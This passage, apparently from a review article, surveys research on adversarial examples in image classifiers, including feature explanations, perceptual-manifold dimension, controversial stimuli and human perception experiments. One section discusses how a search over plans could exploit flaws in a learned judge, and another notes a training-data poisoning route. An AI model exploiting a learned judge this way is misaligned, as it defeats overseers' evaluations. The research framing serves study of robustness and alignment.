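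Even with the standard ℓ∞ attack, the retrained network followed the visible content more often (40.4%) than the hidden pattern (23.7%), a less clear result than in the original experiment. Nakkiran used different budgets, including an ℓ2 limit five times as large as the original one, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues accept the result. They had allowed for other causes in their paper, and they say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also point out that a new network learns nothing from training on the examples that don't transfer to other networks, as they would expect if shared features cause transfer.

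Nakkiran also built a task with no weak direction in the data. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple brightness rule would withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. Later passes made it fit the wrong labels, much as Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier did with the pure-noise images.

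The definition of a non-robust feature also has a problem. Nakkiran objects that every dataset has such features, because any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on the data. In the corner-pixel example, x₁ + 10z equals x₁ on every ordinary picture, so it is just as useful, but a small change to z reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues credit *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) with the similar point that a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can combine into a feature that meets their definition. They reply that networks trained on such combinations would have failed on the ordinary test images. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it relies on the relabelling test, rather than the definition, to separate informative features from uninformative ones.

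The experiment also matters for security. Nakkiran notes that, because the class names are arbitrary, an attacker could alter every training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2, leave all the labels correct, and expect the trained network to give the preceding class's label on 43.7% of ordinary test images.

### Later explanations

The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that networks find real image patterns that people can't recognise, perhaps because our eyes are less acute or because the patterns are spread too finely over the whole picture. This fits the relabelling results but doesn't explain every adversarial example, since Nakkiran's isolated attack exploits no such pattern.

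*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions, so different features have to share directions. A change that slightly raises several unrelated features could then register as a large change in one that matters. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the weakness would lie in how g stores its features, and it could exist even if the classifier and the reference used the same features.

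## How far do the classifier's categories lie from people's?

Explanations based on features usually start from one image and a small change to it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) looks instead at all the images that a network would confidently label "cat". Its authors, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. It contains every image x with

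p(cat | x) > 0.9,

where p is the probability that the network gives. They estimated how many dimensions the set has for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which labels 94.78% of test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. The answer was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was 10 or 20, depending on the measure.

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently labels exponentially many images in ways that people would not. They propose that this causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space lies close to every image.

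### Two ways to count dimensions

Nobody can list every image in such a set, so they collected samples. Each sample starts as noise, with all 3,072 colour values chosen at random between 0 and 1. A program repeatedly nudges the values in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", keeps them between 0 and 1, and stops once the probability passes 0.9. They used up to a million samples to estimate the dimension in two ways.

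The participation ratio (PR) measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along D perpendicular directions, then

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² ÷ (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the PR is 3. If the three variances are 1, 1 and 0.01, the PR is 2.02, so a direction in which the samples barely vary adds little to the PR.

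The two-nearest-neighbours estimate (2NN) uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ^−d of the samples. On a line, half of the samples have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. The fraction is a quarter on a flat surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios. Estimating a high dimension accurately takes an impossible number of samples, and the estimates for networks were still rising at a million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

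| Set of images | Colour values per image | PR | 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | 3,072 | about 250 | at least about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not estimated |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (probability above 0.8) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not estimated |

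### Why such a set might lie near every image

A simplified model shows how dimension could affect distance. If two images consist of random values between 0 and 1, the squared difference between them averages 1/6 per colour value, or 512 in total. Now let the network's cat set be a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on one of these images, and let an attacker start from the other. Along the ellipsoid's own d directions, the attacker can match the starting image as far as the ellipsoid extends. Along the remaining D − d directions, the whole difference remains. The expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is then approximately

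(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius and the last term counts only if it is positive inside the brackets.

For a large ellipsoid with 20 dimensions, the formula gives about 509. For a full-dimensional one with roughly the volume they estimate for the ordinary network's set, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. (The formula alone gives about 11 for the radii they chose, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

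A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but a budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. The model explains why the distance falls as the dimension rises, but not why real adversarial changes are so small. The distance also depends on R as much as on d. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 467 from a typical image, almost as far as a single point.

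### Are the two sets comparable?

The comparison is between all the images that the network classifies as cats with high confidence and photographs from a dataset, but people also accept many other images as cats. Anyone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a tiny change to any colour value, so the set of images that people call cats extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions and, in the strict sense, has full dimension. The same is true of any network's set, robust or not, because the network's probabilities change continuously, and an image with a cat probability of 0.95 has neighbours above 0.9 in every direction.

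The PR can still distinguish the sets because it gives little weight to directions with little variance. Suppose the colour values in a collection of cat photographs have a variance of 0.06 and the collection has a PR of 10. Randomly moving every value up or down by 8/255 raises the PR only to 10.3. Heavy grain with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises it to about 28. So the slight noise that people ignore can't account for the gap between 10 and 3,060.

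Other images that people accept could account for much more of the network's high PR. For example, people would see a cat in an ImageNet-sized image with a 112 × 112 pixel cat picture in the middle and random noise everywhere else. A collection of these images, with the same cat picture but different noise, has a PR of about 112,900, close to that of the ordinary ImageNet network. PR depends on how the samples are chosen, so two samples from the same set can have very different PRs.

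The way Salvatore and colleagues chose their samples favours a high PR. Random noise varies equally in every direction, and a million unaltered noise images would give a PR of about 3,063. The ordinary network's samples gave almost the same figure, so the program had evidently changed the noise very little before the network became confident. In their more detailed analysis, the samples from ordinary networks still look statistically like white noise. Photographs of real cats that the network labels confidently also belong to its set, but a search that starts from noise and stops at the threshold won't reach them.

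The PR and 2NN also don't measure a set's volume. If every image in a set moved 99% of the way towards the set's average, both would stay the same, but the volume would become vanishingly small. A high dimension alone therefore doesn't establish the claim about exponentially many images.

The samples show that close to practically any noise image there is another that the ordinary network confidently labels "cat", though a person would see only noise in both. This large disagreement between f and f* doesn't depend on how one counts dimensions.

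### A prompt that means nothing

The same thing happens with CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with text. It turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, then scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 being a perfect match. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6 against descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The PR of these images was over 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same scenes.

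They then replaced the description with "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" and got practically the same result. The high dimension therefore comes from the way CLIP turns images into numbers, not from the variety of real bedrooms. With that encoding, a program can find a noise-like image that matches any text, even meaningless text.

Photographs are an awkward comparison for the dimension of this set because most of them score below its threshold. A real photograph typically scores only about 0.3 against a vague description of its contents, and white noise scores about 0.25. The images the program found match the words much better, by CLIP's score, than real photographs do.

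### Dimension and robustness across 18 networks

If a large set causes adversarial examples, more robust networks should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found a clear trend in that direction. In the most robust networks, samples from a few classes also became recognisable. The table describes four of the 18 networks. Its last column records how the samples looked to the researchers, who didn't test this with participants.

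| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | PR | Classes with recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | none |
| 43.21% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | dog, horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | horse, dog, deer |

The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample also changed as predicted, from close to zero for the networks with the highest dimensions to about 600 for those with the lowest. In a check on the class "truck", distances from photographs, which matter more for ordinary attacks, were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

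This second trend adds less support than it seems to. When the program only has to change the noise slightly, the samples keep the noise's equal variance in all directions, so a short distance produces a high PR almost automatically.

Confidence may explain part of both trends. Robust networks typically assign their chosen label a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, even when it is correct, so the program has to push an image further to pass the 0.9 threshold. Halving all the scores that a network converts into probabilities would make it less confident without changing any label. Its robust accuracy would stay the same, but its set would shrink and the samples would be further from the noise. A fairer test would match the threshold to each network's usual confidence.

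The study also did not test whether reducing the dimension alone makes a network more robust. It used networks from other researchers, who had trained most of them to resist attacks, and that training could have lowered the dimension as a by-product. The evidence fits the claim that robustness requires a lower dimension, but it also fits the possibility that the training caused both.

Even in the most robust networks, most classes still produce samples that look like noise. The main directions in which the samples vary overlap with those of real photographs only slightly more than expected by chance.

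### Images that make models disagree

A more direct approach is to show people images and ask what they see. Ordinary test photographs are a poor choice for this, because accurate models agree on nearly all of them even if they rely on different features. For example, owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment, so a network might match people's labels by detecting traces of the camera instead of the features people use to recognize animals.

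Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided the need to know f* in advance by creating images on which two models strongly disagree. If model A labels an image 7 and model B labels it 3, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever people say. The experimenter can therefore create the image first and ask people about it afterwards. An adversarial example is the special case in which f* takes the place of one of the two models.

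Their program starts from noise and tries to raise the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability for 7
- 1 minus A's probability for 3
- B's probability for 3
- 1 minus B's probability for 7.

If these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.99, the image scores 0.80. An image counts as sufficiently controversial from 0.75.

They compared nine MNIST models in this way. Thirty people rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digit images, and they could rate every digit zero. When the program generated images to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, the images were usually meaningless to people, even though both models confidently classified them as digits. This still happened when one of the models had also been trained on non-digits.

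ABS best predicted people's ratings. It has a separate model of how each digit is drawn and compares how well each one accounts for the image. But in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, ABS had little resistance to ℓ∞ attacks and usually failed to change its label when the human label changed. A model can therefore match people best on one kind of unusual image and do badly on another. On CIFAR-10, a model that combines classification with a model of the images did best, but no model in either experiment fully explained people's answers.

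### Do robust networks match people?

An image that shows nothing recognisable is an unfair test in one respect, because a standard classifier learns to choose between classes, not to recognise that an image belongs to none of them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for controversial images among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, so even their strangest images contain object-like forms.

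Reznik and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Under standard attacks of that size, the four labelled between 42% and 62% of test images correctly. For every pair of these networks and every ordered pair of eight classes, such as lion and race car, they kept three images, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so ten people saw each one. They chose between the two labels the networks had given and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

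On the images built to target it, each network matched people's choices about half the time:

| Network | Trials on which it matched the person |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The design guarantees that these figures average 50%. In each trial, two networks assign different labels to an image, such as "lion" and "race car", and the person has to choose one of the two, so exactly one network matches the person. The average would be 50% even if all four networks were very close to human vision, or if people chose at random.

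Agreement also stayed near 50% when Reznik and colleagues looked only at images on which all ten people agreed, or only at answers given with certainty, but the average over the four networks had to be near 50% there too.

The individual figures are not fixed in this way. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues generated answers from one network's own preferences and added as much disagreement as they had found between people. That network matched the simulated answers on 85% to 88% of trials. If one of the four networks had been much more like people than the others, the experiment would have revealed it, but none was. In the six pairs, the split between the two networks was never more uneven than 58% to 42%.

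Seventeen other robust networks provide better evidence because they had no part in creating the images, so the design doesn't force their average to be 50%.

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the 17 networks and one person | 67.3% |
| Two people | 81.3% |
| One person and the majority of the other nine | 85.9% |

The difference of 14 percentage points between the top two rows has a 95% confidence interval from 11.9 to 16.0. With two possible answers, random choices would agree half the time. The networks' agreement with people exceeded that level by a little over half as much as people's agreement with each other did. Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't match people more often.

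These results suggest a real gap, but the program chose the images because robust networks disagreed about them, and the 17 networks have similar training and may find the same images difficult. Nobody searched for images that would make people disagree with each other, which Reznik and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to do. The 14 points therefore apply to these images and don't measure how often robust networks and people disagree in general.

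The experiment also doesn't show that adversarial training fails to bring networks closer to people, since all 21 networks had received it. In Golan and colleagues' work, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model on images where it and an ordinary model disagreed. Reznik and colleagues describe this as partial correspondence. Adversarial training controls the labels only within a small distance of natural images, and their generated images can lie anywhere. A network can give every image within 4/255 of a photograph the photograph's label and still place the boundary between lions and race cars where people would not.

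### Are more accurate networks closer to people?

Networks have become more accurate as well as more robust. In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues tested 283 ImageNet networks from the preceding decade to see how a network's accuracy relates to the changes that fool it. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that altered the network's label, then compared the location of the change with a map of the parts people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The maps came from an earlier project, ClickMe.

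More accurate networks needed larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.70. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The most accurate network tolerated changes about as large as some adversarially trained networks did, although it labelled roughly 22% more images correctly. Image size could explain part of this, since some newer networks take larger images and ℓ2 distances grow with the number of pixels. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.72, in ℓ∞, which doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

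The location of the changes, however, matched the human maps less well the more accurate the network was, with a correlation of −0.53. The average match was 0.38 for MixNet-L, which was 79% accurate, and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at nearly 90%. The negative score means that the changes fell slightly more on parts of the picture that people don't rely on. An attack on such a network may be big enough to see but leave the monkey's face untouched, so a person would still easily recognise the monkey.

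Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception. Fooling them took large changes, which matched the human maps moderately well, but the networks were less accurate. Linsley and colleagues got a better combination of these properties with a method called the neural harmonizer. During training, it penalises a network if the parts of a picture that most affect its answer differ from the parts marked on the human map. Fooling a ResNet-50 trained this way took an average change of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate. Successful attacks on harmonized networks also matched the maps better than attacks on any other networks.

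The maps record where people look for evidence, not what they conclude from it. A change to a monkey's face may make the face harder to recognise, or it may be a faint pattern that nobody notices. Linsley and colleagues expect changes in these places to affect people too, which would make the attacks less useful, but they didn't show the altered pictures to anyone. Their attack took only three steps, so a longer search would probably have found smaller changes.

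### A small-scale case of AI misalignment?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that adversarial examples are a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. Fort had already called adversarial attacks on computer vision "a baby version of general AI alignment" in the title of an August 2024 post, which is listed in GreaterWrong's *Adversarial Examples*, an index of forum posts.

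The word "alignment" has two meanings here. In vision research, as *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explains, representational alignment is the extent to which a model's internal descriptions correspond to human cognition. The experiments with controversial images and ClickMe maps test something of this kind. "Alignment" can also mean that a system pursues the goals people intended. A system can have one kind of alignment without the other. A robot could recognise every cat as people do and still harm cats, and a robot that sees cats in random noise could be harmless if it is never shown such noise.

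Still, the two problems have a common structure. Suppose a company trains a network to rate plans, using examples that people have rated. Another program then searches through millions of plans for the one the network rates highest. This is like an attacker's search for the noise image with the highest probability of "cat". If the network is right about ordinary plans but wrong about some unusual ones, the search may well find those unusual plans, even if no one intended an attack.

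*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the vulnerability of all current systems creates serious problems for existing alignment proposals. The speaker in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk that FAR.AI published, is not worried by the usual demonstrations themselves, since nobody gains anything by making a network label a cat as guacamole. But the speaker takes them as evidence of something fundamental, because it is easy to make a model behave badly in settings that do matter.

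The risk grows as the system searches harder. A program that imitates typical examples mostly stays where its training data are plentiful. This is one reason an image generator can produce convincing pictures even though a classifier trained on similar pictures is easy to fool. But when a system searches a very large number of plans for the best one, the plan it rates highest may resemble nothing in the training data. Good results in ordinary use are therefore weak evidence of how the system would behave under a strong search.

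The image results are somewhat encouraging. Adversarial training and the neural harmonizer moved networks closer to people on some measures, and the most robust networks in the 18-network comparison began to produce recognisable animals where ordinary ones produced noise. Some changes designed to fool robust networks also mislead people. If better training keeps narrowing the gap between networks and people, a learned judge might also become reliable enough to withstand a fairly strong search.

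But adversarial training relies on the proximity assumption, which has no obvious counterpart for plans. Changing a single step can make a safe plan dangerous, so people would have to judge each altered plan, and they might not foresee its consequences. Reznik and colleagues' results give reason for caution even with images, where labels are easy to check, because networks that did well within their limit still differed from people when tested beyond it.

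The comparison with vision therefore shows how a system can be reliable on ordinary inputs but fail on inputs found by search. It doesn't show how likely a future AI system is to have harmful goals, and the figure of 3,060 dimensions has no counterpart for human values. People also agree much more about which pictures show cats than about which plans are good. A judge trained on their ratings of plans would also learn their mistakes.

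## Is human perception a fixed reference?

For images, f*(x) has so far mostly meant the label people would give. But people's answers can depend on what someone asks them, how long they may look and who they are. A fuller notation would be

f*(x; question, viewing time, viewers).

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wanted to create adversarial examples for people. If a mistake is any departure from what people see, people can't make one, so Elsayed and colleagues in effect used two human labellings. Labels from a glance at the picture served as the classifier f, and labels from an unhurried look served as f*.

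### A glance and a long look

Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted their visual processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers designed the changes to the pictures by attacking ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. Each colour value could move by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the common limit of 8, and people could see the changes.

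A visible change might cause errors just by degrading the picture. To control for this, the researchers also tested pictures with the calculated pattern added upside down. The flipped pattern is as strong as the original but no longer fits the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. The table shows how many people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on each kind of comparison picture.

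| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The effect was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, estimate that the fitted pattern raised errors by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped one. The group sizes are identical, so their figures probably come from the same data and aren't an independent replication.

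In another test, both answer choices were wrong. People might see an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, they chose the attack's target label more than half the time. Poor picture quality alone can't explain this, because it wouldn't favor one wrong answer over the other. The preference was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

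Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. They have much less evidence for this than for their findings about brief glances. It consists mainly of the printed examples, which readers can judge for themselves, and an email survey of 13 people about one image of a spider that viewers had often taken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit. People still made more errors with the fitted pattern (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%), though some of the difference may be because the fitted pattern covers details that people need. Most answers were correct in both cases, so even this large change did not alter the majority label.

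### Small changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested changes of 2 to 16 steps, a range that includes the usual limits on perturbation size. They showed people two altered versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit. In their fourth experiment, which had 389 participants, one version of an omelette picture, for example, might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. In some blocks of trials, participants picked the more cat-like version, and in others they picked the one more like the other class.

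People chose the version the networks favoured slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. With a change of only 2 steps, they chose it on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in designing the changes chose it on 85.3%. The bias grew with the size of the change. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found small biases.

A person can judge one picture more cat-like than another without seeing a cat in either, so the 52% result does not mean that 52% of people saw a cat. Suppose someone's impression of the first omelette has a strength of 90 for "omelette" and 2 for "cat", and the second has 90 and 3. This person would pick the second as more cat-like but call both pictures omelettes. People made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered images.

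So the change preserves f* if the question is "What is this?" but not if it is "Which is more like a cat?". Small biases could matter to someone who wants to influence a large audience. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that such changes could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they didn't test judgements of trustworthiness.

The experiments also don't show that people use the features that fool networks as much as networks do. Networks changed their labels completely in response to patterns that barely affected people's choices. One possible reason people and networks share a bias is that both respond to subtle statistical regularities in photographs. When people compared changes designed with two kinds of network, they preferred those from the kind that relies somewhat more on shape. Those changes also followed the edges in the picture more closely.

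### Guessing what the machine would say

Changing the question can make people agree with the classifier much more often. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) collected meaningless-looking patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". They told people that a machine had given these images surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. When people had to choose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time.

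Someone can do well at this task without seeing a bagel, because "bagel" is a better guess than "pinwheel" for a round golden blob. Zhou and Firestone make this distinction themselves, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. In the task with altered digits, people had to choose a digit other than the original, so they could not answer with their first impression.

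In another version, they asked "What is this?" and offered 48 labels. By their measure, 90% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance. This question is closer to f*, but people still couldn't answer "nothing" or "an orange blob". For many of the patterns, the honest answer may have been ⊥, Tramèr and colleagues' label for images that people can't read, but participants had to choose the nearest of the 48 labels.

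Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone had counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random matches the machine once on average, so anyone who matched it at least twice was counted as "above chance", as were half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with the machine. They used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which a person and the machine agreed.

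| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the machine's label: its choice or a random label | 74% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label: its first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 10% | 2% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Guess the machine's label for an altered digit | 16% | 11% |

None of the 335 people in the two tasks with 48 labels matched the network's label on half or more of the images. The 10% agreement is about five times chance, but it came largely from a minority of the images. One of these, which the network labelled "chainlink fence", looked like a chainlink fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

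Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people's agreement with the network depends on the labels they can choose from. They offered people four labels for each of ten patterns, including the network's label. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also resembled the pattern, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", for example, the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". They picked these alternatives to be difficult, so the result doesn't measure typical agreement. But the alternatives were all among the network's 1,000 labels, and it still gave "volcano" more than 99% confidence.

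Finally, they generated noise-like images of their own that fooled two networks. People shown three of these images at a time matched them to the networks' labels no better than chance. Zhou and Firestone themselves had doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda. People can often guess how a network will label a pattern with visible features, especially if the other labels offered fit poorly, but this isn't evidence that they would give the pattern that label themselves.

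### Changes that do alter people's labels

All these changes were designed on networks without people's answers, and ordinary networks may be poor guides to what affects people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead used adversarially trained artificial neural networks (ANNs). A "wormhole" is a small change to an image that moves people's perception from one category to a very different one. The researchers changed ImageNet photographs by an ℓ2 distance of at most 30. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and the researchers estimated that random changes of up to 30 don't affect which object people recognise.

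Through an online service, 119 people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each, with no interrupting pattern afterwards, and chose from nine categories such as "dog", "frog" and "crab". The results depended heavily on which network had guided the changes to the images.

- With an ordinary network, people's labels hardly changed.
- With a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category when the aim was simply to cause an error.
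- When the same network aimed for a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

Mixing in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect. The method also worked on ordinary pictures from the internet and social media, where 55% of answers named the target. The errors in the first test were about equally common across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on the short glimpses that Elsayed and colleagues used. Whether people would still make them with unlimited viewing time is unclear.

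This is a much stronger result than a 52% preference between two omelettes, because people here gave the picture a different label. Whether that label is wrong depends on f*. Suppose most people now label a photograph of a dog "cat", and a network does too. Both are right if f* is defined by what people see in 200 milliseconds, but wrong if it is defined by the animal that was photographed.

The budget of 30 is modest compared with the distance between photographs, but larger than the usual budgets. The images have 150,528 colour values, so a change of up to 8/255 in each has an ℓ2 size of at most

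√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.

A change of 30, spread evenly, would move every value by about 20/255, so the experiment doesn't show that people's labels change under the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on images of this size. The deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255 were much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

Random noise is a poor test of whether a budget is harmless. People, like networks, may ignore every random change of a given size and still be misled by a calculated one. A budget that looked safe against attacks on ordinary networks may also prove unsafe against attacks on robust ones, because those attacks are more likely to produce changes that mean something to people. To justify a budget, researchers would have to show people the most misleading changes they can find within it. Even then, better guide models might find more misleading ones, which is why Gaziv and colleagues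 regard their own figures as lower bounds.

Later work has used similar networks for other purposes. *L-WISE* (2024) describes a teaching method in which a robust network selects training pictures by difficulty and enhances them for people learning new visual categories. The learners did better on unmodified pictures and trained in less time. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) designed changes to pictures that raised activity at chosen sites in the visual cortex of three macaques. One site that normally produced 54 to 294 spikes a second averaged 514 for the altered pictures. The researchers found the changes nearly invisible, but they measured only neural activity, not what the monkeys took the pictures to be.

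Reznik and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control of neurons than ordinary ones did. But their own experiment showed that a network can share such sensitivities with people and still disagree with them about categories.

### When people disagree with each other

Averages like Gaziv and colleagues' 60% don't explain the other 40% of answers. People may have made mistakes, the picture may be ambiguous to everyone, or different people may consistently see different things. On the images that Reznik and colleagues designed to make networks disagree, two people agreed 81% of the time on average.

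Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated images of digits that were meant to make people disagree. They steered an image generator trained to produce realistic handwriting towards images that two networks classified differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7, or that one network could not classify confidently. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. Participants disagreed on more than half of the images.

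That is only about six answers per image, so these spreads are rough. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of answers named one of the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10%. With six answers, a digit passes the 10% mark if just one person chooses it, and that person may have pressed the wrong key.

Wei and colleagues then found better evidence that carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement. They tuned one network on everyone's answers and then a separate copy for each person. The personal copies predicted their own person's answers about 5 percentage points better than the shared network did, with improvements for 241 of the 246 people. The improvement was largest on the most divisive images. So part of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences in how people read digits. They also report using two personal networks to generate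 digits that pushed two particular people towards different answers more often than a random baseline did. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the approach to facial expressions, with 66 people judging the emotion in 1,678 generated faces.

An image of this kind may have no single human label. If one person reads a 3 and another consistently reads a 7, a classifier that outputs 3 agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Asking 1,000 people would show how common each reading is, but not which one is correct.

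Most image datasets discard information about how people disagree on labels. CIFAR-10, for example, gives each picture one label. CIFAR-10H, the set of labels used in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), records how people's answers for each picture are distributed over the ten classes. A network trained on these distributions can learn to be unsure about pictures that people label differently.

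### One picture under three references

Suppose 100 people label a blurry picture x, and 60 label it "cat" while 40 label it "dog". An attacker changes the picture slightly to x', which 45 of them label "cat" and 55 label "dog". The classifier labels x "cat" and x' "dog".

| Reference | f*(x) | f*(x') | The classifier's answer "dog" for x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | cat | dog | correct |
| At least 70% agreement | no label | no label | neither right nor wrong |
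| Probabilities | 60% cat, 40% dog | 45% cat, 55% dog | the answer of 55% of people |

Under the majority rule, both f and f* have changed their label from "cat" to "dog", so x' isn't adversarial. If the classifier had still output "cat", x' would be an invariance-based example, even though almost half the people would also choose "cat". Robust accuracy is usually measured against the seed's label, "cat", so it counts "dog" as an error.

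A small shift can also change the majority label when people are divided. A shift of 6 percentage points, roughly the effect in the brief-viewing experiment, would leave "cat" ahead on x by 54 to 46, but it would reverse the label of a picture that started at 53 to 47. The choice of labellers can also reverse the label without any attack. If 60% of a large population says "cat", a random panel of five will have a majority for "dog" about 32% of the time.

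Under the second rule, which Tramèr and colleagues used for their altered digits, such narrow majorities don't count as labels. Neither version of the picture reaches 70%, so the attacker has no reference label to preserve or change, and x can't serve as a seed. "No label" here is different from ⊥, because everyone sees an animal and they disagree only about which one. The rule makes the remaining labels more dependable, but it leaves out the pictures near the boundary between cats and dogs, where a small change is most likely to matter. The result also still depends on the panel, since a random group of ten from the same population would reach 70% for "cat" about 38% of the time.

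A probabilistic reference keeps the disagreement. A classifier that must give one label for x can agree with at most 60% of people, however good it is. One that gives probabilities can match them exactly. A common way to score it is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to each person's answer and lower is better:

- a classifier that says 60% cat and 40% dog scores −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67
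- one that says 99% cat and 1% dog scores −0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.85.

If the only recorded label is the majority's "cat", the order reverses. The first classifier scores 0.51 and the second 0.01, so training on that label rewards a classifier for being more certain than people are.

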